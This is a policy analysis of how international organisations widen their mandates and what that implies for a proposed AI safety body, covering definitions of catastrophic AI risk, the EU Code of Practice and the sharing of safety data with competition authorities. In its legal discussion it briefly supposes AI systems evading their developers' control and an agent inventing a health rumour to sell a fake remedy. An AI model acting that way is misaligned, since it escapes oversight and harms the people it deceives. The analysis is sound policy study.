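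The wording of the founding treaty is one explanation for much of the variation in how far international bodies widen. An open-ended treaty sets no final goal and lets members discover new things to do together, while a closed one states exactly what the members want to achieve. The North American Free Trade Agreement, a closed treaty, hardly changed its institutions in thirty years, while Mercosur, a South American trade bloc with an open-ended treaty, changed its institutions eight times. If the aim is to avoid growth, this supports a single, precisely stated purpose and counts against a framework convention. But governments that don't want to cooperate further tend to write closed treaties, so the stability may come as much from their reluctance as from the wording.

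### The IMF's loan conditions

Governments agreed to create the IMF in 1944 to keep exchange rates stable and to make short-term loans to countries that ran out of foreign currency. Its founding articles required "adequate safeguards" but did not mention conditions on loans. In 1947, the IMF's Executive Board decided that this wording allowed it to attach conditions. Boughton (2024), in *Interpreting and Amending the IMF Mandate, 1944–2011*, traces the modern system to a 1952 plan under which a country received its money in stages if it kept its promises. Members wrote the practice into the articles only in 1969.

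*Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) describes three phases in the growth of IMF loan conditions. In the 1950s the conditions concerned government deficits and the money supply. In the 1970s the IMF began to require countries to keep up payments to private banks. From the 1980s it asked for structural changes to the economy, such as privatization and freer trade. Peru's first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and set no formal targets, while its 1993 agreement was thirteen pages long and covered the deregulation of labour law. The average loan programme had two binding structural conditions in 1987 and sixteen in 1997. Indonesia's programme in the Asian financial crisis had 140 structural commitments of all kinds.

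None of this needed a vote in any parliament. IMF staff negotiated the loan terms, and the Executive Board approved them, rarely rejecting a finished agreement. The only real way for a country to avoid the terms was to borrow elsewhere. Many did so in the 1970s, when private banks were lending freely, and the IMF relaxed some of its terms to win them back. Joseph Gold, who headed the IMF's legal department for many years, objected that the organization had no jurisdiction over economic growth.

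Babb and Buira consider several causes, including a shortage of IMF funds and a change of fashion in economics, and conclude that pressure from the US Treasury mattered most. They call this "mission push" to distinguish it from mission creep driven by officials. Their best evidence is that the IMF took on money laundering and terrorist financing, which its economists knew little about but which mattered a great deal to the US government. Expanding the IMF's mandate by formal amendment was harder. In 1997 a committee of its governors endorsed an amendment that would have given the IMF authority over the movement of capital between countries. The amendment required 85% of the votes, and members dropped the idea after the Asian crisis.

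Public protest, failed programmes and doubts among the staff eventually led the IMF to retreat. New guidelines in 2002 told staff to apply conditions sparingly, and in 2009 the Board gave up binding structural conditions. Babb and Buira doubted in 2004 that the guidelines would work, since stricter ones in 1979 had failed and a loan to Turkey in 2003 still required 38 actions in advance. Boughton, who could look back over a longer period, describes 2000 to 2011 as mostly a time of retrenchment. The retreat came about twenty years after the widening, and the IMF's research on climate and gender began to grow soon afterwards. In 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that "we must make the IMF the IMF again".

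The IMF is a good precedent for an AI body that approves training runs. A developer who needs permission is much like a government that needs a loan, and staff could add requirements with each approval without changing the treaty. But the IMF's borrowers were mostly weak states with few votes, while most of the companies applying to an AI body would be American or Chinese, and their powerful governments could object on their behalf.

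### The International Energy Agency and climate policy

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the first oil crisis, to coordinate their response when oil supplies fail. According to AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026), it has since taken up renewable energy and net zero, the goal of emitting no more carbon than the world removes from the atmosphere. In 2021, under its executive director, Fatih Birol, the agency published a roadmap to net zero, which the British government had requested before hosting that year's UN climate conference. Both agency officials and member governments therefore contributed to the change.

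The International Energy Agency's founding agreement requires unanimity before members take on new obligations. A scenario in a report creates no obligation, so members did not have to vote on it and none could veto it. By the definition of drift used for an AI body, this would be influence, not drift, but the United States still threatened to leave over it. *US Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green-Leaning Energy Forecasts* (Natter, 2025) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in 2025 that he preferred reform to withdrawal. On 19 February 2026, at a meeting of energy ministers in Paris, Wright gave the agency a year to drop net zero.

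The United States pays about 14% of the budget of the International Energy Agency, which has 32 members, according to Industrial Info's *US Threatens to Leave International Energy Agency over Climate-Focused Forecasts*. In response to Wright, Birol said that the agency had not decided whether to keep its net-zero scenario. Washington was also two years behind on its payments, according to Mathiesen and Munster's *US two years behind on payments to energy club* (2026). European members restated their commitment to cleaner fuel, according to Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026). The deadline expires in February 2027.

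The IEA can't penalize anyone, so it is a weak guide to an AI body's powers over developers but a better guide to its reports. An evaluation team at the AI body could begin publishing on AI and unemployment without new authority, and a large member could object only after the fact, by withholding money or leaving. At the IEA, either step would also weaken the agency's work on oil emergencies.

### The WHO's AIDS programme

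The WHO's AIDS programme, set up in 1986, grew quickly and then shrank. A year after creating it, the WHO required every outside effort against AIDS to fit its own global strategy and made itself the only channel between donors and recipient countries, according to *Disease in a Debt Crisis*. A government that wanted funds had to accept the WHO's strategy in full. Few international officials have claimed such control over a subject so fast, though the programme was always within the WHO's mandate because AIDS is a health matter.

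The World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, approved the global AIDS strategy. Poor countries had little choice but to accept it, but donors did not depend on the WHO and soon turned to other programmes. In 1996 UNAIDS, a joint programme of several UN agencies, took over coordination. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002 and a large American programme in 2003, as *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* describes. The WHO kept its influence over treatment guidelines. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* attributes its wider decline in the 1990s to weak leadership, falling budgets, donors who reserved their money for particular programmes, and the growing role of the World Bank.

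Governments remained interested in AIDS but came to see it as a problem for schools and development agencies as well as doctors, and they gave the wider task to a new body instead of enlarging the WHO. They could likewise create a separate body for AI's effects on jobs, which would fit Klein and Patrick's proposal for many overlapping institutions.

Control over money ended the WHO's claim to be the gatekeeper, but it is a blunt way to restrain an organization. *The Trump presidency* reports that after the United States decided in 2025 to leave, the WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced ten divisions to three programme areas. American money had paid for about a quarter of the core work of the WHO's health emergencies programme, the part of the organization whose work is closest to what an AI body would do.

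### The organizations that nobody counts

The IMF and the World Bank, which people usually cite to argue that narrow bodies always widen, are a poor sample because they are famous partly for having widened. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 narrow bodies widen, and that journalists and scholars write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. A reader who knows only the 14 they wrote about would conclude that 71% of narrow bodies widen, when the true rate is 20%.

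The data sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lenz and colleagues include only organizations with at least 30 permanent staff. Liu includes only those that advertise jobs, which leaves out small treaty offices such as the Benelux Union, with its 49 employees. Organizations that closed early rarely appear. If finding new work helps an organization survive, the survivors will have widened more than the average body.

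How much the gaps in the data matter for AI depends on what kind of body governments create. The data most often leave out small offices with no inspectors. A body that tests models and counts chips would belong with the larger organizations, which the studies cover fairly well and which expand more often. The missing cases therefore weaken the claim that narrow bodies in general tend to widen, but they give less reason to expect that an AI body of this kind would stay narrow.

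Some well-known narrow bodies have kept to their task. The Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated international mail since 1874, could easily have justified expanding in May 2020, when only half of international postal items were reaching their destination. Debre and Dijkstra report that it mostly provided analysis and shared good practice, and ran a few small projects such as delivering protective equipment to UN field operations. It has little power over anyone, though, and no large member would gain much from giving it more.

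The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a harder test, because it makes binding rules and large members have tried to widen it. Debre and Dijkstra found that it did little in the pandemic beyond updating some trade statistics. Earlier, the European Union and others wanted it to write rules on investment and competition policy, which would be close to the economic regulation that critics fear from an AI body. Many developing countries refused, and because the WTO decides by consensus, members dropped both subjects from its negotiations in 2004. Consensus also let the United States stop work that the WTO was founded to do, by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, the appeals court had too few to hear a case.

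## Whether the word "catastrophic" can keep its meaning

An AI body could take on new subjects without any change to its treaty if officials or member states began to read "catastrophic" more broadly. In the dispute over SB 1047, the critic's best textual evidence was a clause on other grave harms, which left the list of catastrophes open. In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, that has no such clause. New York has since adopted SB 53's definition, and the European Union has its own definition of a related idea, "systemic risk". Drafters of a treaty on AI catastrophes would probably borrow from these texts.

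### Three definitions now in law

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI legislation, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material. The risk must be that a developer's work on a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident".

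The model must also do one of three things in that incident. It could give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes any risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model.

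SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a broader reading of its definition of catastrophic risk would mainly create more paperwork. The same reading would matter much more in a treaty that let officials refuse permission for a training run.

California has also made it hard for officials to change its definition of "catastrophic risk". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". Only the legislature can change any of these definitions. A treaty could similarly let technical staff propose new computing thresholds while leaving the definition of harm to the member states.

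New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed in its final version by Governor Kathy Hochul on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's almost word for word. An earlier version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also had stricter tests of causation, requiring that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it. Legislators removed both tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

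New York halved the casualty threshold in its AI law and loosened the law's causal test, largely to match California's. Members of an international body might press for similar changes to match their own laws, without any new evidence about the danger.

Both laws make economic drift harder by not counting a fall in a company's share value as property damage, even though they define property to include intangible property. Without that rule, an official could quickly reach $1 billion by adding up investors' losses after an AI-assisted cyberattack. New York's law also lets a developer argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm.

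The EU's definition is much broader. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and lists no causes. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act that explains its purpose without creating duties, goes further towards speech, mentioning harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

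Article 3(65) does have one strict condition, that the risk be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. European legislators chose this broad definition at the outset, so it is an example of open wording, not drift.

### Sixty deaths and a rumour

Drafters or officials could stretch a definition like California's in four ways. They could drop the list of causes, add up small harms to reach the numerical threshold, treat contributing to a harm as causing it, or replace the threshold with a phrase such as "society as a whole".

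Suppose someone asks a frontier model to write a persuasive post claiming that a treatable infection clears up by itself and that the usual medicine is dangerous. Readers share the post widely. Over the next month, 60 people in several countries believe it, refuse treatment and die. Doctors later conclude that 20 of them would have lived with the medicine.

The 60 deaths exceed California's threshold, but the law as enacted does not cover them. A person requested and published the post, so the model did not act without human oversight or evade control, and nobody used a weapon. If similar claims were already circulating, the exclusion for publicly accessible information would also apply.

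Without the list of causes, the outcome would depend on the words "single incident". The text only requires the deaths to arise from one incident, so a court could decide that the post was the incident, even though the deaths were spread over a month and several countries. A laboratory leak might also kill people over several weeks in different places. The phrase would offer more protection if the model had given the same bad advice to 60 people in separate conversations.

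If drafters also removed "single incident", officials could add up unrelated harms involving the same model. A chatbot with 600 million users would reach 60 deaths if one user in ten million died after following a bad answer. Almost any widely used product would then count as catastrophic, including some that prevent far more deaths than they cause.

The causal test determines which deaths officials may count. If they count only people who would have lived without the rumour, the total is 20, well below the threshold, but they might count all 60 if the rumour need only have contributed to a death. California and New York already use the looser "contributed" wording, so they rely heavily on their lists of causes and on the single-incident rule.

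If a definition of "catastrophic" included a phrase such as "society as a whole", officials would not need to count deaths. They could act against a rumour that had killed nobody by arguing that it reduced trust in medicine. They could cite a precedent, since the WHO treated false health claims as part of the Covid-19 emergency.

| Wording | Does it cover the rumour? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
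| California and New York, as enacted | No | None of the three causes applies |
| The same, without the list of causes | Possibly | Whether the post is a "single incident" |
| Without the list or the single-incident rule | Yes | The rumour contributed to 60 deaths |
| The same, counting only deaths the rumour caused | No | Doctors attribute 20 deaths to it |
| Harm to "society as a whole", with no other condition | Yes | Officials need no deaths at all |
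| EU Article 3(65), as enacted | Probably not | A much weaker model could have written the post |

The EU result is surprising because the EU's list of harms easily includes a deadly rumour, but the condition about advanced capabilities excludes it. The result would change if the post's success had depended on something only the strongest models could do, such as tailoring a different argument to each of several million readers.

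California's list of causes is the best protection for speech in these texts, though it has gaps. If an AI agent invented the rumour by itself to sell a fake remedy, that could count as theft by false pretence, which is on the list. Few people would call that drift, since fraud is already a crime. The wording about evading a user's control is more worrying, because an official might argue that a medical chatbot evaded control when it ignored its instructions and repeated the rumour. Treaty drafters could prevent this by limiting loss of control to cases in which nobody can correct the model or shut it down.

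### The EU's list, from first draft to final text

The EU has already tried to turn an open definition of systemic risk into a working list. The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies could follow to comply. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper by Torchio and Goodger (2025) for the European Policy Centre, reports that nearly 1,000 participants were involved.

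The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes manipulation and large-scale discrimination among them, alongside dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The entry on manipulation was very broad. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarizes it as covering large-scale disinformation or misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "oversimplification of knowledge".

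CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organization, called the evidence for several catastrophic risks weak and complained that discrimination came last on the drafters' list. It wanted them to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, and to add privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to the list. It argued that companies would prioritize whatever was on the list.

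CDT Europe also warned that the drafters were endangering free expression. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and what counts as disinformation often depends on the reader's politics. CDT Europe therefore asked for narrower definitions as well as a longer list. Because it asked for both, the participants are hard to divide into those who cared about safety and those who cared about speech.

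The second draft, in December 2024, required companies to assess five risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the word "disinformation" from the entry on manipulation, but gave election interference as an example and referred to "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour". Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the list, with a note protecting lawful expression. Torchio and Goodger describe assessing discrimination as optional from this draft onwards, but the draft still required it.

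The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to the list of risks that companies could choose to consider. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the drafters counted only risks that came strictly from high-impact capabilities. It argued that a widely used model could spread existing prejudices much further, even if it needed no special ability to repeat them. In April, the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) protested that leaving such risks out would mislead companies about their duties under the Act.

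Pressure also came from the opposite direction. According to Torchio and Goodger, companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, and American officials tried to influence the text. That may have helped shorten the list, but the drafters also had a legal reason to remove discrimination from it. Bias is common in weak models too, so it doesn't fit well with a definition limited to risks specific to the strongest models.

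The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published on 10 July, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. This is narrower than the first draft's language about trust in the media, but manipulation is still the listed risk closest to political speech.

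Discrimination and false content still appear, in a lesser role. When companies look for other systemic risks, they must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, economic security, concentration of power and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". Each company then decides whether any of these meets the Act's definition. In practice, companies have considerable freedom to leave them out, and officials have some basis for asking why.

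A lone believer's post about medicine would probably not be "strategic distortion", though an organized campaign could be. The European Commission's incident rules are much less selective. A company must report within ten days of learning that its model "directly or indirectly" led to one person's death. It has fifteen days to report a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so some cases of discrimination will reach the regulator anyway. California's law is narrower, but it also requires companies to report a loss of control that injures one person. Small incidents can give warning of large ones, but officials at a catastrophe-only body with similar rules would soon have files on many harms that are not catastrophes.

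The drafting history is some evidence that lists don't always grow. The Code's list of required risks shrank from six to four in eight months, under a law broad enough to support a longer one. But companies could refuse to sign a voluntary code, and they would have less bargaining power under a binding treaty. Pressure to expand the list has also continued. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) has asked for it to cover threats to elections, including disinformation campaigns. Torchio and Goodger want discrimination added when the Code is reviewed, in 2027 at the latest.

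A fixed computing threshold can also widen a law's reach without anyone changing the law. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. Without an update, rules written for a few of the world's most powerful models will apply to many ordinary ones.

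### From voting machines to election rumours

The closest case of a security mandate extending to speech is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 to help protect critical infrastructure. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Like the EU's definition of systemic risk, this definition sets no numerical threshold and lists no causes.

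The first step came in January 2017, before CISA existed. After Russian interference in the previous year's election, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, designated election systems as critical infrastructure. The designation covered voting machines, voter registers and polling places, among other things. Some state officials objected, but Johnson did not need a vote in Congress.

CISA's staff then moved from the machines to what people said about elections. A task force on foreign influence began work in 2018. State and local election officials sent the agency posts they thought were false, and CISA forwarded them to social media companies, a practice known as switchboarding. During the 2020 election it ran a "Rumor Control" website that answered false claims. In 2021 the task force became a team covering both foreign and domestic misinformation. That November CISA's director,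 Jen Easterly, said "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", by which she meant people's ability to tell truth from falsehood.

Each step was plausibly connected to the one before it. Voters need to trust the count as well as the machines, and false claims can destroy that trust whether or not a foreign government started them. By the end, though, a cybersecurity agency was sending Americans' political posts to the companies that could remove them.

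Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused CISA in June 2023 of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had already sued the federal government. A district judge ordered several agencies in July 2023 to stop pressing the platforms to remove lawful speech. That October an appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government's contacts caused the restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause new ones. The justices did not decide whether CISA had broken the law.

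CISA defended itself by saying it had never censored anyone. It told companies in its messages that it was not recommending any particular action, and the companies applied their own rules. Officials also argued that false posts about when or where to vote can stop people from voting and so threaten the election itself. Some of the work, such as the website, only added information. The defence is strongest for false voting instructions and weakest for disputes about whether an election was fair, which are a normal part of politics.

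The agency had stopped forwarding posts by the 2022 elections, while the lawsuit was in progress. The larger cutbacks came in early 2025, when the new Trump administration put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave and ordered a review of the agency's election work. The administration also ended federal funding for a centre that warned election offices about cyberattacks, a service plainly within CISA's original task. Later that year it proposed cutting the agency's budget by $491 million, citing censorship among its reasons. Local officials therefore lost protection against hackers partly because of a dispute about speech.

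For an AI body, the most troubling part of this history is how little authority the widening required. A cabinet secretary and agency staff made the important decisions, under a definition that Congress had not changed. CISA had no power to punish a social media company, whereas a developer could feel strong pressure to comply with an informal request from a body that approves its training runs. The American checks would also be hard to reproduce. A congressional committee could demand documents and witnesses, citizens could sue, and voters could replace the government. An international body would need equivalents in its treaty, such as a closed list of causes and a court open to companies and users.

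### Two institutes that narrowed

Governments can also remove subjects from an organization's work, as Britain and the United States did with their AI safety institutes in 2025. When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after a summit in Paris that had dropped "safety" from its title.

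The British government said that the institute would focus on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement also added work under the heading of security, creating a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. These are serious crimes, but most cases would fall far below the thresholds in SB 53.

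In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Unlike the British announcement, his did not say that staff would stop working on bias. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

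The American centre was soon testing political content again. Its new instructions included looking for malign foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison.

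The evaluation was not content regulation, because publishing a test does not set rules for what a model may say. But it shows how easily a security institute can return to examining political speech when its government believes a rival is behind it. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty would make that harder.

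## Whether safety data would reach competition authorities

A precise definition of catastrophe limits what the body may act on, but not who else may use its files. Competition authorities review mergers and investigate cartels, and trade officials enforce export controls. Both often know little about what happens inside AI companies, while a body that tested models and counted chips would know a great deal.

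If a competition authority used those files, the body would not have drifted in the strict sense, since it would have made no rule and penalized nobody. Drift would begin when inspectors collected information because a competition authority wanted it. Developers might not care about the difference, because either way information they had handed over for safety would be affecting the market.

### What the files would contain

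*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a fairly complete list of the safety data that might be collected under an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and the national regulators it would monitor. Developers would give notice of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment that included the abilities they expected the model to have. Data centres would send usage reports, and independent testers would examine models before release. A registry would give each advanced chip a unique number so that auditors could follow it from owner to owner.

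| Record | Use to a competition official | Use to a trade official |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Estimating each developer's share of computing capacity | Tracing chips that reached a country under export controls |
| Size of training runs | Noticing that rivals have all cut back at once | Judging how far behind foreign developers are |
| Test results | Checking a claim that a company is too weak to survive without a merger | Choosing which models to put under export controls |
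| Release plans | Looking for coordinated launch dates | Preparing restrictions before a foreign product arrives |

Release plans are especially sensitive because frontier models come out so rarely. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year, so one notice could reveal a company's main product for the coming year. The usage reports would be anonymous, but that offers little protection in such a small industry. If one developer's data centre is twice the size of any other, its competitors will recognize its report.

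Trade officials would have a legitimate claim to some of this data. Belfield would build on existing export controls by allowing only countries with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips. Audits would help show that nobody had smuggled any, so an official who searched the register for smuggled chips would be using it for its intended purpose. Competition officials have no comparable role in the plan.

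Competitors might learn from safety data too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which companies that rent out computing power would check that customers had notified the authorities before renting them a large amount. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop their own models. They already know how much a customer rents, but they might learn from the notice what the customer was planning to train.

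### Five developers and a merger

Suppose the body's records cover five developers with 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the declared compute. Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. It is close to zero when there are many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. For these compute shares, it is 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750. If the largest developer bought the fourth-largest, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares (2 × 40 × 10 = 800), to 3,550.

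American officials would presume that such a merger was illegal. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, applies this presumption if a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut it. The merger would also exceed the levels in the 2010 guidelines, which were an increase of 200 points and an index of 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Trump administration kept the stricter 2023 version. In an FTC announcement in February 2025, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "stability is good for the enforcement agencies".

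In smaller deals, whether the presumption applies could depend on how the body counts compute. A merger of the third and fifth developers would add 200 points, enough for the presumption today but not under the 2010 guidelines, which required more than 200. A merger of the fourth and fifth would add exactly 100, and the presumption now requires more than 100. If the fifth developer had 5.1% of the compute instead of 5%, the increase would be 102 and the presumption would apply.

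An official who relied on these figures could still be badly wrong, because the guidelines measure shares of a market for competing products, and compute is only an input to those products. A company with better algorithms can win customers with fewer chips. Some developers use many of their chips for research that never becomes a product. A developer of open-weight models may strongly influence prices through copies that other companies run on their own machines, none of which would count towards its share. The totals would also depend on whether the body credited a rented chip to its owner or to the company using it.

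The records would probably also leave out much of the industry, since a body concerned with catastrophes has no reason to count small users. Suppose the five developers hold only 60% of all AI compute and thousands of small companies hold the rest. The developers' true shares would be 24%, 15%, 12%, 6% and 3%. The index would be about 990 before the merger of the first and fourth developers, which would add 288. Neither American test would be met, because the index would stay below 1,800 and the merged company would have exactly 30%.

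Compute shares could still help an authority see which developers might expand. A developer with many chips and few customers may be a strong competitor in two years, which this year's sales would not show. Merging companies already have to give authorities their own documents, so the body's files would be most useful for their information about other developers.

### How European law passes information on

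The EU already has a channel of this kind. Under its AI Act, national agencies called market surveillance authorities check AI products. Article 74(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires them to report every year to the Commission and to national competition authorities any information they come across that "may be of potential interest" for EU competition law. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in policing, the surveillance authorities can see the developer's documentation and its training and testing data. They can also obtain source code if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient.

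The Network Law Review's *What competition experts should know about the AI Act* describes a guide by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who argues that this reporting duty indirectly extends the powers of competition authorities. They normally have to suspect a breach before they can demand documents, and must explain how the documents relate to it. Safety inspectors need no such suspicion, and can pass on what they find. Earlier versions of the clause would have required reports "without delay", but legislators changed this to once a year during the negotiations. The same article keeps the quicker timetable for banks, and says national supervisors should tell the European Central Bank without delay about anything relevant to its own supervision.

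Article 74(2) does not cover the test results of frontier models. According to the European Commission, its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. But the Commission is also the EU's competition authority, so the people who read frontier test results work for the same institution as those who review mergers.

Member states have also been slow to set up the national channel. They had until August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states. It is too early to say how much information will pass through this channel.

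The Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule comes close to purpose limitation, the principle that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another. However, the article preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information, so it probably does not prevent a report under Article 74(2). It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Confidentiality keeps documents from the press and competitors, but it does not stop officials in another department from reading them.

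### The Spanish banks

The most useful ruling on what such an official may do next is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 1992* (1992), usually called Spanish Banks. In 1988 several Spanish banks and their association submitted a filing to the European Commission, hoping it would clear or exempt their agreements. The Commission had to send copies of such filings to the national authorities. Spain's competition authority later brought a case against the banks over certain services and commissions, and the banks complained that it was acting on what they had told the Commission.

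The court decided that national authorities could not use the filings as evidence, either in an investigation or to justify a decision. Companies that notified an agreement accepted the risk of disclosing it in return for protection from some fines, and the court reasoned that national penalties based on the same filing would undermine that bargain. But officials did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could use what they had read to decide whether to open a case, provided they then proved the facts with evidence obtained under national law.

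Suppose a competition official reads notices in the safety body's files showing that three developers postponed training runs in the same month. The official could not use the notices to prove a joint slowdown, but could open an inquiry and demand the companies' emails. If the emails showed an illegal agreement, the notices would have led to a penalty without being used as evidence. Lawyers for other companies would see this and might advise their clients to put as little as possible in their next safety reports.

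Legislators can also override the court's protection. The judges said that authorities may not reuse information "in the absence of an express provision" that allows it. Article 74(2) expressly allows inspectors to pass information on but does not specify whether the recipients may use it as evidence, so a court would have to settle that. The EU changed the rules in competition law twelve years after the ruling, and since May 2004 its competition authorities have been able to exchange confidential information they collected themselves and, within limits, use it as evidence.

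Even this limited protection would not apply to an international body, because the ruling binds only authorities that apply EU law. The body's treaty would need its own purpose limitation and a court or tribunal to enforce it. A competition authority with grounds to ask could still demand the same documents directly from the developer.

### Weapons inspectors and bank records

In two earlier cases, information collected for one purpose was used for another that a powerful government preferred. Neither case involved competition law, but both involved the kind of access that an AI body would need.

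In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began inspecting Iraq to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Member governments, above all the United States, provided experts, surveillance flights and listening equipment. The inspectors accepted some eavesdropping to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had also placed listening devices in the commission's remote-monitoring equipment without telling its leaders, and had collected Iraqi military communications for their own purposes. American officials defended the eavesdropping as help for the inspections.

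The agencies did this without a vote in the Security Council, and Iraq had no effective way to object, though it had repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. When the story broke, UNSCOM had already left Iraq, having withdrawn in December 1998 just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. A year later the Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from their governments. That corrected the weakness for later inspections, but the agencies still had the information they had gathered.

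An AI body would begin with a similar weakness, since few countries have people who know how to inspect a frontier data centre, and those countries are home to the companies with the most to gain from one another's secrets. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would both receive everything the technical staff learned, so neither would need a hidden device. Iraq, however, had lost a war and had to accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, whereas the United States and China could each restrict the other's inspectors if it suspected spying, at the risk of ending the agreement.

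The second case began with SWIFT, a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funds. It could do this because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in the United States. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006, and Belgium's privacy regulator concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

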